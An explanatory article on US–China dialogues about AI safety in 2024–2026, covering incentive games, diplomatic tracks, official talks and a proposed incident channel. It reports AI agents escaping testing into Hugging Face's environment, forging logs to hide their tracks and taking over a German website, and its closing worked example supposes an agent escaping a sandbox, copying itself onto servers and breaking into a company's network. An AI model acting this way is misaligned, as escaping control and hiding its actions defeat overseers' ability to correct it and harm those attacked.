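# International dialogues on AI safety and the role of mediating states

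## Why rival states talk about AI risk, and the forms such talks take

International dialogues on AI safety are meetings at which governments, scientists or policy experts from rival countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They centre on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. Some are official talks between governments. Others bring together scholars and former officials who speak only for themselves, and many states also take part in summits and United Nations forums. Several smaller countries, including Singapore and Switzerland, have sought a role as hosts or brokers. Yet when the United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after a break of more than two years, they dealt with each other directly. It is therefore unclear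 what a third country can add, and this depends partly on why rivals would discuss AI safety at all.

### Risks that cross borders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), produced with more than 100 experts, sets out the evidence on the dangers of AI. According to a summary by IISD, a Canadian policy institute, the report distinguishes malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Four dangers stand out for rival governments, and a government acting alone can only partly deal with each.

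Criminals and terrorists can use AI models made in other countries. Many developers, including nearly all the Chinese ones, publish their models so that anyone can download and run them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can then modify a model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. If only the United States or only China banned such releases, a group that wanted help with a biological weapon could still use the other country's models.

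AI-run cyberattacks raise a similar difficulty, because each side faces threats from models that it does not control. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. It withheld the model from the public but let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use it to strengthen their defences. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

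Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the direction of the people responsible for it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a case in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) from the US company OpenAI escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent. A worse case could harm people everywhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" that falls on both the developer and its rival.

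The remaining danger is military escalation. Xiao warns that one government could mistake the other's technical failure, such as a false warning or an unintended cyber action, for a deliberate attack, and might have little time to discover the mistake. Caution by the government that suspects an attack can only partly reduce this risk, because the government whose system failed has the information needed to tell whether it was an attack.

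### The incentive problem

States that face the same danger from AI do not necessarily become more cautious, because a rival may use the time spent on longer testing to pull ahead. In September 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump resisted further guardrails on the ground that the United States had to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

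The table below simplifies the problem. Each government either races or acts cautiously, slowing down and testing where it does not understand the dangers. The first number in each pair is the United States' ranking of the outcome, and the second is China's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is cautious | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

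Both governments do best if both are cautious. But a government that expects its rival to race does better to race as well, since 2 is better than 1. Suppose the ranks measure how much each outcome is worth, and *p* is the probability that the rival will be cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Caution is worth more only if *p* is greater than one half. Other numbers would move the threshold, but in any version of this game a change in one government's beliefs about the other can alone change its choice.

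In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They assume that states put their own survival first. Because a race would threaten every participant with war or loss of control, they argue, each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it thought that others would.

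Other writers see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone ranks 4 and mutual caution only 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance achieves nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a positive "rivalry coefficient", so a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The two camps differ mainly over whether governments fear a disaster more than they fear coming second. Which game applies may also depend on the subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats limits on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, the textbook name for the game in the table.

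Beliefs about the size of the risk matter as much as beliefs about the rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 points per round if both play unsafe and 1 if both play safe, so without a risk of disaster both would be better off racing. Before counting disasters, expected totals over the whole game are in the ratio 68 to 59 in favour of racing. Mutual safety becomes the better result once the chance that a racing player loses everything exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent, though unsafe play remains more tempting in any single round. Two governments that put the risk at 5 and 20 per cent would therefore disagree about whether they had a common problem.

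Roussel and colleagues combine these considerations in a model of two states that can race or pause. They assume, based on surveys of researchers, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause without any need for diplomacy. If they are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, and talks are of little use. Between these extremes, the states face the situation shown in the table, and the outcome depends on trust. The model also covers unequal states, where the leader would pause but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. The result for nearly level states is discouraging, given the shock that Xiao describes in Silicon Valley at how close Chinese models had come to American ones. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments have growing reason to pause because people increasingly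 perceive the danger. However, much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which are an uncertain guide to what the two governments think.

### What talks can change

Talks can give governments better information to act on. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could reduce disagreement about how large the risks are.

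Talks can also change expectations. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents and found areas of overlap between the two countries. A government that learns of precautions its rival already takes has reason to raise its estimate of *p*. MacCarthy and Schonander favour talks of this sort, in which each side explains what it does for its own reasons and neither bargains for concessions. They cite the 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

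Agreed procedures are a more concrete result of such talks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. A prompt warning could give the other side a reason to wait before retaliating. The channel's value depends on which incidents qualify and what each side tells the other, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that both were unclear at the time.

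Talks are much less effective with a government that prefers to win the race. Such a government also has a strong incentive to claim that it is cautious, so its assurances alone are weak evidence. Katzke and Futerman therefore base their case for cooperation on verification, meaning ways to check whether a state is keeping to an agreement. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI. That is a strong assumption if the same companies and data centres serve both purposes.

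### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks" by the standing of the participants. The definitions below follow the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that runs its own dialogues, and *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

| | Who attends | Whom it binds | Publication | Route to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
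| Track one | Leaders, ministers and diplomats who can commit their governments | The governments, to the extent that they agree | Often a joint statement, separate official summaries or a treaty | Direct |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Nobody | Usually little, so that officials can depart from their talking points | Officials report back to their agencies |
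| Track two | Scientists, scholars and former officials who speak for themselves | Nobody | Sometimes a joint statement or proposal, but not who said what | Briefings, memos, personal contacts and articles |

A process can move from one track to another. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of track two discussions that later became official negotiations. Unofficial meetings can also help states keep communicating when official talks break down.

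Track two differs from a back channel, though the two are easily confused. Peter Jones, who wrote a book on track two, explained in the magazine Canadian Government Executive that people in a back channel follow instructions from their governments and negotiate quietly on their behalf, while track two participants have no instructions and should not act as if they had. Track two participants usually meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers face what Jones calls the "autonomy dilemma". Well-connected participants can get a hearing from officials but tend to think like them, while independent participants may have fresher ideas that no official will read. A sponsor who sets conditions on funding can also destroy trust in the organiser.

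The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs ran into most of these difficulties during the Cold War. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists called on colleagues from both blocs to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes an invitation-only network that tried to pass its ideas discreetly to governments. At a 1962 meeting, US and Soviet scientists developed the "black box" idea for detecting a rival's nuclear tests. Rethinking Security (2025) describes these as sealed boxes of instruments that would monitor seismic activity.

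It is harder to say how much influence Pugwash had. A review of the historical literature by Open Philanthropy, a US funder, found a fairly strong case for its influence, citing people involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences with a part in the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, the kind that seismic instruments are best suited to detect. Kraft and Sachse call the question of influence "thorny" and add that participants never set aside their national loyalties during the talks. Eaton's support also became a liability. He accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, anticommunists used the connection against Pugwash, and the group struggled for money after dropping him.

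### Who takes part

The United States and China have the most influence over how fast and how carefully companies develop frontier models. AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge but cannot commit a state, a division that Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". AI safety institutes, which go by various official names, are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, and they supply some of the expertise that states lack. The United Nations gives a voice to states without frontier models. Middle powers have significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but are not one of the two leaders. Some of them hope to act as mediating states by providing a venue, proposing terms or helping to verify an agreement.

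### Short chronology

- **2023:** The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track two series with American and Chinese scientists, issues a statement that *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes.
- **November 2023:** The United States and China both join the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in the United Kingdom.
- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva.
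- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **November 2024:** AI safety institutes from several countries launch an international network without China.
- **February 2026:** Bengio and colleagues release the second International AI Safety Report in the month of India's AI Impact Summit.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI.
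- **July 2026:** Singapore's AI safety institute releases *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
- **September 2026:** The White House announces the Super Intelligence Dialogue, its name for the talks with China, and both governments confirm the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.
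- **December 2026:** Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

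## Official talks between the United States and China

Diplomats and national security officials ran the official talks on AI between the United States and China in 2024. Since September 2026 the talks have been part of the two countries' trade negotiations, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The presidents announce the main decisions at their own meetings, and Bessent and He handle the work in between. Each government publishes its own account afterwards, and the two often differ.

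| Date | Place | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Exchange of views |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to open a government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He | First AI session within the trade consultations |
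| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By the American account, agreement on human involvement in military decisions |
| Mid-December 2026 (planned) | Miami | Trump and Xi | |

### Geneva, May 2024

The first meeting followed an understanding Biden and Xi reached in San Francisco. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the leaders of the American delegation were the senior director for technology at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator attended in support, according to Geopolitechs'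 *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

China assigned the talks to the officials who manage relations with the United States rather than to the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs concludes that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The United States wanted a specialised channel on AI misuse and security.

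The delegations came to discuss different things. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society argues that the American delegation, too, lacked people from bodies that test frontier models. Its leaders specialised in technology policy, so the two accounts differ mainly over how much technical knowledge such a delegation needs. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a shared project, though both governments signalled that they wanted to continue the talks.

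### Two years without talks

After the Geneva session, the United States and China did not hold another for 28 months. Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, but the Geneva channel lapsed after the US presidency changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the channel depended on diplomats and White House officials and did not include agencies with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

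That explanation is incomplete. The United States did have a technical body that continued after the Biden administration, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By Asia Society's own account, CAISI's officials had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers either. According to Geopolitechs, a plainer reason is that the Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks and focused on chip exports and computing power.

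Contact continued through unofficial dialogues at universities and think tanks, which *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes as an informal network. Some Chinese experts also publicly asked for official talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

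### The restart in 2026

The agreement to resume talks came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun formally announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. Bessent counted the AI talks among the three most important results of the visit, alongside those on trade and investment. He expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about eighteen.

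The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington. Officials discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the session was part of the eighth round of the countries' trade consultations and that Bessent and He led the two sides in the AI discussion. The ministry did not name any technical agency in its statement, which was carried by 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an arrangement from an earlier round in Kuala Lumpur.

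The ministry said that follow-up work would continue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry claimed only that the New York talks were the first AI dialogue within those consultations, although the headline could suggest that they were the first between the two countries.

At the White House on 24 September, Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Late the next evening, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News reported that the summit produced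 no major breakthroughs, but analysts in its report valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, and whether the dialogue met in November

The White House had said the next meeting of the dialogue would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

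Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention one, and neither did Bessent in the television interview about the trip that AsiaOne covered. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by 5 December. Unless officials met without announcing it, the governments either missed the date they had set or counted the presidents' conversation as the next round.

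Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump told Fox News that he expected Xi to attend, as Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported from unnamed sources that the United States had cut back the G20 agenda and already saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The pending issues are mostly about trade. AsiaOne expects final decisions on tariff cuts and the tariff truce to be made in Miami, and neither government appears to have announced an AI session there.

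### Two accounts of the same meetings

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; raised the misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Interviews by Trump and Bessent, no formal announcement | Formal announcement of a dialogue between the governments |
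| New York, September 2026 | "Very successful" | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", to meet by November | A dialogue on "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | A call by Xi to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control |

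The adjectives carry little information because diplomats use them for most meetings. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported Bessent's assessment of the New York meeting, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the Chinese description. Both descriptions covered trade as well as AI.

American and Chinese accounts of the September agreement use different terms for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz noted, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Shenzhen account that Xiong published uses the Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's words and the term for super intelligence when reporting Trump's. Beijing seems willing to report Trump's term but not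 to adopt it.

The difference over Shenzhen matters more. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Even the American version leaves the scope unclear, because in the interview that AsiaOne quoted, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would exclude many military decisions. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell what either government believes it has accepted.

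### Why finance and trade officials lead

Bessent leads the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that he already ran. He also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. Singer recalls Bessent warning that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, He Lifeng, is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, part of the Communist Party's top leadership. He Lifeng oversees finance as well as trade negotiations with the United States.

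The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability and a similar department in China's Foreign Ministry could have run the talks instead. However, Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work if the dialogue focuses on how companies test and release models, because large commercial interests are at stake.

Holding AI talks through the trade consultations has advantages. Both lead officials have high rank and access to their presidents. The consultations have also continued, reaching their eighth round in New York, while the Geneva talks were never followed by a second round. In his November speech, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside the new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The AI talks are thus part of a wider set of arrangements that both governments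 have reasons to preserve.

The AI talks are vulnerable to trade disputes because they share an agenda with tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side and Chinese purchases of American soybeans and coal. A quarrel over any of these could delay work on AI. The US side is also short of staff. The Treasury has not traditionally played a large part in US AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle with the number of agencies that want to take part.

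The lead officials also do not control all the policies under discussion. The Commerce Department restricts chip exports and houses CAISI. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, although the Treasury has no command over military forces. China's armed forces follow advances in AI through their own network of offices, which reports separately from the civilian ministries. An agreement between Bessent and He on military AI would therefore need the support of institutions that neither of them runs.

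### Fragmented governments

Asia Society argues that this kind of fragmentation may be a more immediate limit on the talks than distrust. To negotiate about frontier models, a government has to test them, judge the security risks, weigh the effects on industry, conduct the diplomacy and obtain political approval. In both countries, different bodies are responsible for these tasks. Asia Society calls this division within each government the "expertise-authority gap", because the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority and those with authority often lack the expertise to evaluate a frontier model.

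CAISI is the main American example. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

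Security agencies have more authority but a narrower view of the problem. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process, led by these agencies, to measure what new models can do in cyberattacks. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order does little about biological risks or loss of control. The Department of Energy also has some of the relevant knowledge. Its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting since April 2024.

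In China, too, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and none of them specialises in the risks of frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and polices online content, the industry ministry deals with technical standards, and the planning commission coordinates investment. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the others. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, several of which test models, but it does no testing itself. Some of the people best placed to influence Xi's view of AI, such as his chief of staff, Cai Qi, may rarely meet foreign negotiators.

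If the two presidents agreed to exchange testing methods, officials would still have to decide which tests to discuss, what results they could disclose and how dangerous a result would have to be before anyone acted on it. If no agency could settle these questions for its own government, negotiators would have nothing firm to offer. A presidential endorsement then "produces a channel rather than a process", as Asia Society puts it. The incident channel fits this description so far. EconoTimes noted that nearly two months after the presidents agreed to create it, public statements still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.

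Fragmentation is hard to separate from distrust as an explanation for the lack of practical results. Governments can reorganise themselves when they think a subject is important enough, and some of the American disorder resulted from recent decisions, such as the removal of Burns. A government that expects little from its rival also has little reason to build an agency for dealing with it. Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental, and claims only that fragmentation explains why political will so often leads to nothing practical. The talks to date partly support this claim. The presidents could make a short statement of principle, as in Lima, without much technical staff, but measures that need continuing technical work have made less visible progress. Asia Society expects those measures to take at least one to two years.

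### Chips for safety

Because the same officials handle trade and AI, they could try to exchange a concession on one for a promise on the other. The best-known version is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax export controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States rejected this exchange in 2024 and should do so again.

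The two halves of the bargain are very unequal. Once installed, chips add to a country's computing power and the seller cannot easily take them back, whereas a promise about safety is hard to check and easy to abandon. But Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should help manage the risks of a technology that the United States is trying to deny them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States defines alone, aisafetychina reports. However, Cai proposes exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and deepfake detection, which both sides could offer without any change to the chip rules.

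Access to models raises a similar suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, but Asia Society warns that in Washington this can sound like a request for sensitive American technology.

In November 2026 US policy moved further away from a bargain over chips. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced model China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had placed few orders for it. He also played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. Such differences affect the talks directly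 because Bessent negotiates with China, while Lutnick's department writes the rules that China most wants to change.

The new restrictions strained the relationship but did not stop the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts listed the restrictions among several developments that could test how far the improvement in relations would go.

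### Scepticism, leaks and cover for racing

Bessent and Singer argue that the talks serve American security, because criminals and terrorists could misuse powerful models from either country. Singer acknowledges that sceptics of the talks include former US officials, and he considers their doubts appropriate after the failure in Geneva. He replies that China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the lab's results resembled his company's.

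Another concern is that a dialogue about safety could give away valuable information. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, his science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Singer would therefore restrict what each side shares. He would let experts compare how they organise red teams, which are groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the weakness, but not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or what specialised biological knowledge goes into the models. He also wants US officials to work closely with AI companies to avoid disclosing trade secrets by mistake.

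These limits would reduce the risk, but they would also make the advice less helpful. Advice on how to organise a red team may be too general for an experienced laboratory, and the most useful details are often sensitive. The June 2026 executive order adds to the difficulty by making the US government's main cyber benchmark secret.

Some critics fear that governments will use friendly talks to deflect calls for restraint while they keep racing. American officials have been open about wanting to win. Shortly before the New York session, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He sees no conflict between this and the talks, because he considers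 a rule that humans must approve major military operations unrelated to competition.

Bessent's reply works for measures that slow neither country down, such as a warning after a serious incident, but not for longer testing before release, which could reduce a country's lead. Trump's openness makes the accusation that the talks provide cover less persuasive. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Anyone who follows his statements would have little reason to think that the United States is slowing down.

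### An agreement without a reported mediator

Neither government named a third country as a mediator in its account of the 2026 agreement. One may have helped quietly, but there was no obvious need for one. The presidents met three times between May and November, a frequency that Bessent called historic in the speech that Newsroom America summarised. Every meeting in 2026 took place in the United States or China, rather than in a neutral country such as Switzerland, where the 2024 delegations met.

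Influential people in both countries also regard AI as a matter for the two countries. In interviews quoted by Geopolitechs, Trump told Fox News that the race was mostly between the United States and China, and Bessent referred to "the two A.I. superpowers". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued in May that only these two countries could lead the world towards effective AI governance. Cai disagrees with that approach and warns against a closed club of technological powers that leaves out developing countries.

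Direct talks of this kind depend on the two presidents being willing to keep visiting each other. If they stopped, the trade consultations could still move to a third country, as they did for the Kuala Lumpur round, and the AI dialogue could move with them.

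## What the United States and China discuss

The United States and China have published only a few sentences about what their AI talks cover. In September 2026, both confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. Almost all the information about the other subjects, which include military decisions, cyberattacks and the testing of new models, comes from American officials or unnamed sources.

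### The incident channel

On 20 September Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Four days later a New York Times reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, to confirm that China had agreed to an emergency hotline. Guo pointed to China's earlier statement on the trade consultations and suggested asking the responsible department (北京日报, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). China confirmed the channel on 26 September, after Xi's visit had ended.

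The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The Chinese State Council used the same words but wrote "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes this omission in the American text. Bessent had proposed limiting the channel to national security, but neither sentence includes that limit. The channel could therefore be wider than he proposed, or officials may have postponed deciding its scope.

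The definition matters because minor incidents can be useful warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that in the spring of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The July attack on Hugging Face involved nearly 700 OpenAI agents. Officials who looked only for threats to national security would probably have ignored the German case, although it was an early sign that such agents could act outside the company's control. A lower threshold would catch more of these signs, but it would also give governments more reason to withhold reports, because each one reveals a weakness to a rival.

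Some serious incidents would be hard to report however the two governments defined a reportable incident. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), they could run it without safeguards. But the government of the country where this happened might not want its rival to know about the theft.

It is also unclear who would send and receive a warning. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as, for now, an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a useful system would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. In Sun's view, it could work without strategic trust as long as both countries accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani of the S.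 Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubted that the two governments would use it effectively, and noted that companies had no part in it, though they would usually be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

Earlier communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The September texts do not commit either government to answering calls.

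### A worked example

Suppose an American company is testing a new model as an agent in a closed environment. The agent finds a way onto the internet, copies itself to rented servers and breaks into the network of a Chinese payments company. The two governments have published no procedure for this, but to use a channel effectively they would need to take roughly the steps below.

| Step | What has to happen | Where it could fail |
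|---|---|---|
| Detection | Company staff notice the escape and stop the test | The agent hides its tracks, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do by forging logs |
| Report | The company tells a US agency what the agent is doing | The company fears lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Assessment | The agency decides that the case counts as an incident | The governments have no shared definition |
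| Warning | Bessent's office tells He's office that the attack is an accident, and sends server addresses and a technical contact | Officials hesitate to reveal how the agent works |
| Check | Chinese technicians compare the warning with their own logs and block the agent | Gaps in the warning make it look false |
| Reply | China confirms receipt, reports the damage and asks questions | Agencies that could retaliate do not hear about the warning in time |

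Every step takes time, and the agent keeps working while it happens. If its copies doubled every two hours, a twelve-hour delay would leave 64 times as many to remove.

The Chinese side would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose its officials at first consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning in 80 per cent of accidents, and a false one as cover in 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning would then raise the probability of an accident to about 89 per cent. If they expected false warnings in 40 per cent of deliberate attacks, it would rise to only about 67 per cent. Technical details would therefore make a warning more credible. An attacker can easily claim that an attack is an accident, but is less likely to hand over the server addresses, because they would help the victim to end it.

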